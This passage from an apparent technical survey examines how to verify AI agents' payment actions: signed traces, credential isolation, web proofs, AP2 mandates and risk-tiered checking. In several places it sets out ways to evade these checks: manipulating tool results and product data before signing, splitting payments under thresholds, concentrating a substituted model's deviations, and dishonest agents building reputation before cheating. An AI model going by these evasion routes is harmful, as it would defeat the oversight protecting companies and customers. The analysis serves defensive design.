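The second check catches a payment under a contract that the company has since revoked. If the company only publishes a new policy and leaves the old contract in force, the payment still passes. The check also compares the type of action with the permitted scope, so it catches a substituted payee or amount only if the company has written them into that scope. Each payment must refer to one decision, but the rule as written doesn't prevent two payments from referring to the same decision, so the company would need to add a single-use rule.

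#### The soundness bound

An attacker succeeds if the validator accepts a run that broke one of the scheme's guarantees. In simplified form, Rhodes and Kang limit the probability of this to

ε_crypto + ε_trace + ε_inputs + ε_clock

The first term covers forged signatures and hash collisions. The others are the probabilities that a real effect is missing from the trace, that the agent used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. If these three are one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, the total is about one in 9,000, and stronger cryptography would hardly change it.

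Those numbers describe accidents better than attacks, since ε_trace is close to 1 for an attacker who can pay without leaving a record. The bound also has no term for a stolen gateway or recorder key, because the proof assumes both keys are safe.

In tests on one computer, the scheme added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. In 10,000 trials of each attack, the validator rejected every altered trace and every payment without a gateway decision. However, it can only reject payments that appear in the trace. It also checks the trace after the payment has been made, so its certificate can delay the agent's next job but can't reverse the payment.

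### Why only one component should hold the credentials

To prevent unrecorded payments, Rhodes and Kang separate the planner, which proposes actions, from the gateway, the recorder and the effector, which carries them out. Only the effector has the credentials to move money. Before each payment, it must send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement.

If no other credentials work and nobody has stolen the recorder's key, every payment has an earlier entry in the trace. A fraudster who takes over the language model can make it request a bad payment, but the model has no password to bypass the gateway. This design applies complete mediation, a long-standing principle in computer security that requires a system to check every access to a protected resource.

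Every payment the effector makes is in the trace, but an entry in the trace doesn't prove that the money moved, because the effector could crash after recording a payment and before making it. The company should therefore compare the trace with its bank statement, which would also reveal payments made with leaked credentials. The arrangement also stops all payments while the recorder is down.

Zhou's certificates stop working when an agent's tools change, which blocks some other ways around the check. For a closed-source tool, however, the certificate covers only the published description, so a tool that gained a hidden payment function under the same description would still pass. An agent that already knew the bank password and had a general web tool on its approved list would also pass.

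### Data from outside services

To pay a supplier in euros, the agent might fetch an exchange rate from a website. The hosting firm that runs the agent could change the rate before it reaches the agent. Ordinary web encryption (TLS) doesn't protect the company from this. The hosting firm is one end of the encrypted connection and holds the same session keys as the website, so it could forge the website's reply.

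*VET Your Agent* combines two remedies. The first is a proxy on attested hardware, which passes messages to and from the website and signs a record of them. The second is a web proof, which uses a third party called a notary. The firm and the notary jointly act as the website's visitor, and neither can complete the connection alone. The notary never sees the readable text, but it signs a commitment to the messages. The firm can then reveal the exchange rate while keeping its password for the service hidden.

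The researchers timed both methods on calls to commercial language models. The table gives seconds per message.

| Model | No proof | Attested proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
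| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Web proofs slow down as a conversation grows because each call sends the earlier messages again. The paper describes the overhead as typically below threefold, but by the 32nd message it is higher than that for four of the five models. Summarising old messages would reduce the slowdown. The size of the model has little effect on the overhead. Web proofs don't require the model's provider to change anything.

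The researchers also built a trading agent that uses the proxy for public market prices and uses web proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain secrets. An authenticated trading decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with the proxy. Either would be fast enough for an invoice.

#### What a proof of origin leaves open

Both methods show that a particular server sent particular data. Neither checks whether the data is true, so a false delivery report from the warehouse's website would pass. Similarly, a web proof can show that a model provider's server sent a reply, but not which model produced it.

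The proof may also be old. *VET Your Agent* has no protection against replay, so the firm could present last week's exchange rate with last week's valid proof. The paper suggests adding trusted timestamps. Even then, the firm could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked. And if the notary helps the firm cheat, or someone steals the notary's key, the signature is no longer good evidence even of where the data came from.

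### Signed payment mandates

When an agent shops for someone, the merchant and the card company need evidence that the customer gave permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, provides it in signed documents called mandates. In version 0.2, from April 2026, a checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate authorises the payment.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the final basket. Both mandates include a hash of that signed basket, so nobody can move the payment mandate to a different purchase. If the customer is present, they approve the basket on a trusted screen that no language model controls. Otherwise, the customer signs "open" mandates in advance, which limit what the agent may buy and spend and include the agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific basket, and deterministic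 code checks them against the limits.

Suppose an office manager signs an open mandate for ten chairs at no more than $100 each, and the agent buys ten children's chairs at $95. All the signatures are valid, and the purchase is within the limits. The mandates prove that the manager allowed a purchase of this description, and they would be good evidence in a dispute about permission. They don't show that the chairs are suitable or that the price is fair.

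An attacker can exploit this without forging anything. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high risk. Product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents influence the basket before anyone signs, and the signatures don't protect any of them. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats, using a test system because no complete public deployment was available. They concluded that valid signatures don't ensure a purchase reflects the customer's intent when someone has manipulated the information behind it.

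To prevent several purchases under one permission, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so this rule can't be the only protection. Aviv and colleagues therefore require the verifiers to reject closed mandates that have already been used and to enforce the total budget across purchases.

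Payment organisations are now building on this work. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains card-payment standards, is developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what the customer authorised.

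### A checklist for the moment of payment

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends rechecking the action, policy, permissions and scope, and using up the approval, in one indivisible step immediately before the effect. For the invoice, the company should confirm that:

- The evidence covers the exact instruction, including the account number, amount, currency and invoice number.
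- The step that releases the payment also uses up the approval and marks the invoice as paid.
- In that same step, the system compares the policy, permissions and supplier record with their current versions.
- Only the payment component holds working bank credentials, and someone regularly compares its log with the bank statement.
- Outside data is recent, and the company has a reason to believe the server that sent it.
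- The person who gave permission had the authority to do so and saw the details that matter.
- After a lost reply, the system asks the bank what happened before it tries again.

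## Choosing how much checking an action needs

Those precautions make sense for a large payment, but for an order of printer paper they would cost more than they save. The company's agent handles both, along with tasks that involve no money, so someone has to decide which checks each action gets.

### Start with the result

If the company can easily check a result directly, it has little reason to also require a proof of inference or an attestation. Those methods are more useful for results that nobody can check directly, such as a risk assessment.

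*AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, sorts tasks by how easy they are to verify. Code checks outputs that have a formal test, statistical methods cover a second group, and people help with the rest. The paper leaves the implementation for later. One example it gives of a formal test is a hash of the input and output, which shows only that nobody changed the record, so a wrong answer would pass. Sorting by ease of checking also doesn't account for the stakes, since a €20 order and a €50,000 invoice are about equally easy to compare with a database.

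The company can choose among checks by answering these questions in order:

1. Can it check the result itself cheaply? If so, it should do that first and pay for further evidence only if the check leaves important errors uncovered.
2. How much could it lose by accepting a wrong action? This includes everything else the same fault or the same person could do before somebody stops it.
3. Can it undo the action? It should subtract only the money it would really get back.
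4. How soon would an error show? A fault that shows up the next morning can't repeat for a year.
5. Who would gain from an error? If nobody would, the agent's past error rate is a fair guide. If somebody would, that person will look for the cases the check misses.
6. What does each available method cost, and how long does it take? Some may not be available. *VET Your Agent* points out that attesting a model behind a commercial provider's interface would require changes to the provider's own systems.

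*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents delegate work to each other, uses similar factors. It also describes a threshold below which negotiating and verifying a task takes more effort than the task is worth.

### The rule, applied to four actions

The company should choose the method with the lowest total of

checking cost + delay + wrongly rejected work + (probability of wrong acceptance × loss)

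The probability of wrong acceptance is the chance that the action is wrong times the chance that the check misses the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also includes the cost of redoing work that a check correctly rejects. The table leaves out this cost because it is small compared with the other amounts in most of these cases.

All the inputs below, in euros per action, are assumptions to show how the rule works. They are no substitute for a company's own figures.

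| Action, chance of error, loss | Method | Checking and delay | Wrongly rejected work | Errors missed | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising a public report (5%, €2) | No check | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 (lowest) |
| | A second model compares it with the report | 0.05 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| | An employee compares it with the report | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 10.01 |
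| Reordering supplies (2%, €20) | No check | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | Code checks item, price and quantity | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.11 (lowest) |
| | A clerk approves the order | 2 | 0 | 10% | 0.04 | 2.04 |
| Paying an invoice (1%, €50,000) | No check | 0 | 0 | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| | Code compares it with the records | 0.05 | 0.60 | 5% | 25 | 25.65 |
| | The same, and a clerk phones the supplier | 17.05 | 0.60 | 0.5% | 2.50 | 20.15 (lowest) |
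| Deploying code to the payment system (2%, €500,000) | Tests | 2 | 5 | 30% | 3,000 | 3,007 |
| | Tests and review by engineers | 1,000 | 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 2,030 |
| | Tests, review and a machine-checked proof of the payment rules | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | 200 | 1,730 (lowest) |

A proof of inference for the invoice would cost only a few cents more, but it would probably prevent very few of the remaining errors. A wrong invoice that passes the comparison is usually based on a false record, which would lead to the same error whether the right model or a substitute processed it.

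Some of these choices change easily. The second model is worth using if a bad summary would cost more than about €3.30, and an employee should read the report if it would cost more than about €660. The phone call saves money only for invoices above about €38,000, and it would stop saving money for the €50,000 invoice if fewer than about 0.76% of such invoices were wrong. A clerk's approval for supplies would be worthwhile only for orders of nearly €1,000 or more.

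*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same comparison for moving up one level of checking. The extra cost must not exceed the expected loss that the move prevents. The phone call meets this condition because it costs an extra €17 and prevents an expected loss of €22.50. The paper also shows that even a perfect check helps little if most errors arise after it, as when somebody changes the account number between the call and the payment.

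For the code, the company may do better by limiting the loss than by checking more. Suppose it first sends only a small share of payments through the new version, so that a bug can cost at most €50,000 before somebody notices. Tests alone then total €307, compared with €1,550 for all three checks. This works only if the bug shows up during the trial, and a fault in the year-end accounts would not. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest capping the value of transactions for agents without a good record.

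The timing of checks also matters. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that coding agents solved 76.6% of test tasks when 4% of their steps were checked, all in the closing phase. They solved 75.0% when every fifth step was checked, which covered 21% of steps. The difference is small, but checking only in the closing phase took far fewer checks.

### When a cheap check should lead to a better one

The table assigns the same method to every action of a given type. The company could instead use a quicker, weaker check to decide which invoices need the phone call. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to minimise the number of strong checks plus weighted penalties for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. It shows that the best policy sets two thresholds on the weaker check's score. The policy rejects actions that score below the lower threshold, accepts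 those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong check.

Suppose the cheap check gives each invoice a probability w of being correct, the phone call costs €17 and never errs, and wrongly refusing a good invoice costs €100. Accepting a €50,000 invoice without a call has an expected cost of (1 − w) × €50,000, and refusing it has an expected cost of w × €100. The company should refuse when w is below 17%, accept when it is above 99.966%, and phone in between. For a €20 order, the call is never worthwhile, because the cheaper of accepting and refusing has an expected cost of at most about €16.67, which is less than the price of the call.

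These thresholds assume that the score is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the invoices it rates at 90% are correct. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a check that rates every invoice at the overall percentage that are correct is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling correct invoices from incorrect ones.

Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results come in, without assuming that the score is calibrated. It sometimes sends an action to the strong check even when the score is high, because otherwise nobody would learn how often actions accepted on a high score are wrong. The algorithm guarantees a limit on the share of wrong actions that get through over time. But a wrong €20 order and a wrong €50,000 payment each count as one error, so a company would need separate limits for different amounts.

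Sometimes the best choice is to refuse without checking. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that remembers a delivery address from sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. Their analysis depends on whether the check could change the decision.

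For example, suppose there is a 28% chance that the address is out of date, a check gives the right answer 95% of the time, and not shipping costs €10. If a lost parcel would cost less than about €11, the agent should ship even after a failed check, so the check is pointless. If it would cost more than about €500, the agent shouldn't ship even after a successful check, because the remaining 2% chance of a wrong address makes the expected loss more than €10. A check can help only between those amounts, and only if it is cheap enough.

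In simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues' method spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let through a harmful action by the paper's main measure. When every action was checked, the rate of harmful actions was 23.67%, although the agent also proceeded much more often. So a system that can only check and proceed may be less safe than one that can also decline to act.

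### How "low stakes" misleads

#### Many errors with one cause

Suppose the agent places 1,000 unchecked supply orders a year, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong order costs €20. The average loss is €400 a year, whether or not the errors are connected. If the errors are independent, about 20 orders go wrong each year, and a loss above €800 is very unlikely. If they all come from one cause, such as a misread unit in the supplier's catalogue, the company on average loses nothing in 98 years out of 100 and €20,000 in each of the other two.

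The agent's record would look perfect until then. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here because it assumes independent trials, and 300 orders that succeed or fail together count as one trial.

For orders like these, the company should compare the cost of checking with the total value at risk, not with the €20 at stake in each order. The total depends on how long the fault can run. With a limit of €200 a day and a review every five working days, it is €1,000. The company also needs to cap its possible losses at an amount it can afford, since even an acceptable average loss can come with a small chance of bankruptcy.

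#### Small actions that add up

If only payments above €38,000 require a phone call, a fraudster can avoid the call by splitting the €50,000 invoice into two payments of €25,000. Xia and colleagues therefore require permission limits in their model of agents on blockchains to hold even when an agent combines transactions that are each allowed. To do the same, the company would need to add up payments by payee, by agent and over time before choosing a check.

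Updating a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it redirects every later payment to that supplier, and those payments will then match the approved account. A score based on the amount moved would be zero, so the company should instead treat the update as if it were all of those payments.

#### An attacker who chooses where to cheat

Zhou calculates that if a verifier reruns 50 randomly chosen requests and all the answers match, a substituted model could still differ from the original on up to about 9% of requests, at 99% confidence. That may be acceptable if the differences are random, but an attacker can concentrate them on requests that involve money.

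Suppose the agent's 1,000 actions in a month are 980 supply orders of €20 and 20 invoices of €50,000. The invoices are 2% of the actions and 98% of the money. If an attacker corrupts all 20 invoices, 50 random checks have about a 36% chance of missing every one. If the attacker corrupts only one, the chance of missing it is 95%. With the same 50 checks, the company could instead check all 20 invoices and 30 of the orders.

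The table has the same weakness, because its chances of error are averages. Once a fraudster finds an invoice that passes the comparison, both the chance of an error and the chance of missing it go up.

### Graded trust or an unbroken chain

Researchers disagree about whether weaker evidence is ever enough. Xia and colleagues argue that high-stakes autonomous agents need strong cryptographic guarantees, while lower-risk assistants may work acceptably with reputation or deposits. Under *ERC-8004*, security should be "proportional to value at risk", with examples ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis.

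The economic argument for matching checks to the value at risk is strong. Paying a clerk €2 to approve each €20 order would prevent only a few cents of expected loss beyond what simple code prevents, and the clerk could phone suppliers about large invoices instead. But someone has to know the value at risk, and *ERC-8004* doesn't explain how to calculate it. The agent's owner lists the forms of trust the agent supports, and may leave the list empty.

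Xia and colleagues also warn that, in applying graded trust, companies are settling on attested hardware by default, and that a break in this hardware would undermine everything built on it. A million actions that all rely on one manufacturer's chips can therefore be a large risk, even if each is worth very little.

Zhou takes the stricter position that every step must be verifiable. Suppose one agent reads an invoice, another matches it with an order and a third proposes the payment. Zhou proves that if nobody can verify what the first agent ran, nobody can trace the proposed payment back to a legitimate computation. Perfect evidence for the other two agents doesn't help, because they may have correctly processed a number that the first agent made up. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) builds in this requirement. Each step's proof includes a check of the previous proof, so if one fails, no later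 step can produce a valid proof.

Zhou's theorem is correct, but it concerns where a result came from, not whether the result is right. The payment system can still compare the proposed amount with the order, wherever the number came from. Lean's kernel likewise accepts a valid proof even from an agent nobody trusts.

A check at the end can also be more useful than proofs of most of the steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 1% chance of error, about 18% of runs will contain at least one error. A final check that catches 95% of those runs would leave about 0.9% of all runs with an undetected error. Proofs that the declared models ran would not reduce the 18% if the errors are the models' own mistakes.

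Zhou's remedy is less strict than the theorem suggests. If an unverifiable agent has to be in the middle of a chain, Zhou recommends a checkpoint after it, where a person, attested hardware or a second run restores trust for the later steps. A company that puts strong checks only at such points is already varying the strength of its checks from step to step.

The stricter view is right when no later check can catch the error. Suppose one agent summarizes 400 customer complaints in one page, and another uses that page to decide which supplier to drop. If the first agent leaves out every complaint about one supplier, a proof of the second agent's work has almost no value. The stricter view is also right for an unverified agent that holds bank credentials, because it can use them before any check at the end of the chain.

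So the company can accept weak evidence for a step if a reliable check would catch a mistake in that step before it caused harm. Without that check, the whole chain is only as trustworthy as the step, however minor it looks.

### Sending each request to one of three levels

*AZR* (Virani, 2026), a University of Colorado paper, proposes a system that automatically chooses how much checking to apply to requests for AI services on blockchains. The system gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and sends it to one of three levels of checking.

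| Score | Checks | Assumed share of requests | Assumed cost to check on the blockchain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.30 | Attested hardware | 40% | 50,000 gas |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | The same, with a challenge window | 40% | 150,000 gas |
| 0.70 and above | Both of these and a cryptographic proof | 20% | 280,000 gas |

Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Virani reports an average of 103,000 gas per request for BERT-Base, a small language model, which is 61% less than the roughly 265,000 used when every request gets a proof.

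However, the figures in the table give an average of 136,000 gas, a saving of about 49%. Virani attributes the lower number to processing ten requests in a batch, but the paper's formula for batches adds a share of the fixed costs to the average and so can't reduce it. For requests at the top level, the calculation also includes only the gas for the proof, although they need the other two checks too.

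The saving depends heavily on the mix of requests, which was assumed rather than measured. If 80% of requests were high-risk and the other two levels made up 10% each, the average would be 244,000 gas and the saving about 8%. The gas figures also exclude the cost of producing the proofs, which is the larger expense for most models.

Virani labels much of the rest as projection. The proving times for smaller models come from earlier work, those for a 7-billion-parameter model are extrapolated from a trend in BERT-Base, and those for larger models are purely analytical. Virani measured the speed of attested hardware directly but had not yet built a complete prototype. The claim that 80% of requests finish within five seconds follows mostly from the assumption that 80% of them don't need a proof.

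The paper's May 2026 estimate of four hours to prove one request to the 7-billion-parameter model is now far too high. Sable can prove a longer run of a model more than four times the size in about a minute and a half. Faster proofs make the top level practical for more requests, so there is less reason to send so many to the lower levels.

At the top level, users get an attested answer immediately and the proof later. The proof adds protection only if the company waits for it before paying, just as it would have to wait for a challenge window to close.

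The middle level's two protections, the hardware and the challengers, can fail from the same cause. Virani multiplies the chance that the hardware fails by the chance that no challenger responds. With three independent challengers who are each online 99% of the time, the chance that none responds is one in a million. If the hardware fails once in 1,000 cases, the combined risk is one in a billion. But Virani also notes that an attacker who can break the hardware and silence the challengers together only has to get past the hardware. The challenge window then adds no protection, and the risk is one in 1,000.

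### Who sets the score

Virani's score is a weighted sum:

0.41 × value + 0.29 × exposure to attack + 0.30 × data sensitivity

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Virani fitted the weights to 10,000 artificial requests labelled according to a policy set by whoever governs the system. The fitted score reproduced the labels well, but Virani acknowledges that this test is circular. It shows that the score matches the policy, not that the policy recognises real risks. At the upper threshold, 4.3% of high-risk requests still went to the middle level, and an attacker would try to make requests that do the same.

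The weights can also leave a high-value request without a proof, which the paper doesn't discuss. A request of the highest possible value, with public data and a fully trusted operator, scores only 0.41. With public data, it reaches 0.70 only if its exposure to attack is also at the maximum. On a scale that ends at €100,000, the €50,000 invoice gets about 0.2 for its value. If the other two parts are low, attested hardware is its only check. Requiring a proof for every request above a certain value would avoid this.

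People can also manipulate the inputs. Virani lists under-reporting a request's value and splitting the request into smaller ones, and says that splitting is hard to prevent. The proposed defence against under-reporting is a deposit, with a penalty larger than the amount a cheater saves by posting a smaller deposit. But this comparison leaves out the €50,000 that a thief is after. The operator's deposit also shrinks as the score falls, so under-reporting the value reduces both the check and the penalty.

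The exposure score includes the operator's reputation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. In Virani's system, the inflated reputation would qualify the operator for weaker checks.

Letting the receiving agent decide how much to check is risky for the same reason. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that, in repeated games, the four most capable models it tested cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when a partner had always been reliable. They kept checking more if the partner had failed early on. Checking less saves effort with an honest partner, but a dishonest one can behave well until a large payment is at stake and then cheat.

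Outside scorers may not solve the problem either. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposed standard for verifying agents, specialist providers give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results, so a client may have to accept the score without knowing the reasons for it. The score also rates the agent rather than each action, so it doesn't distinguish between ordering paper and paying a €50,000 invoice.

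The company's payment system should calculate the score from the instruction it is about to carry out. It can use the amount, the total paid to that supplier this month, and whether the account number has changed recently. The agent's description of a payment as routine shouldn't affect the score.
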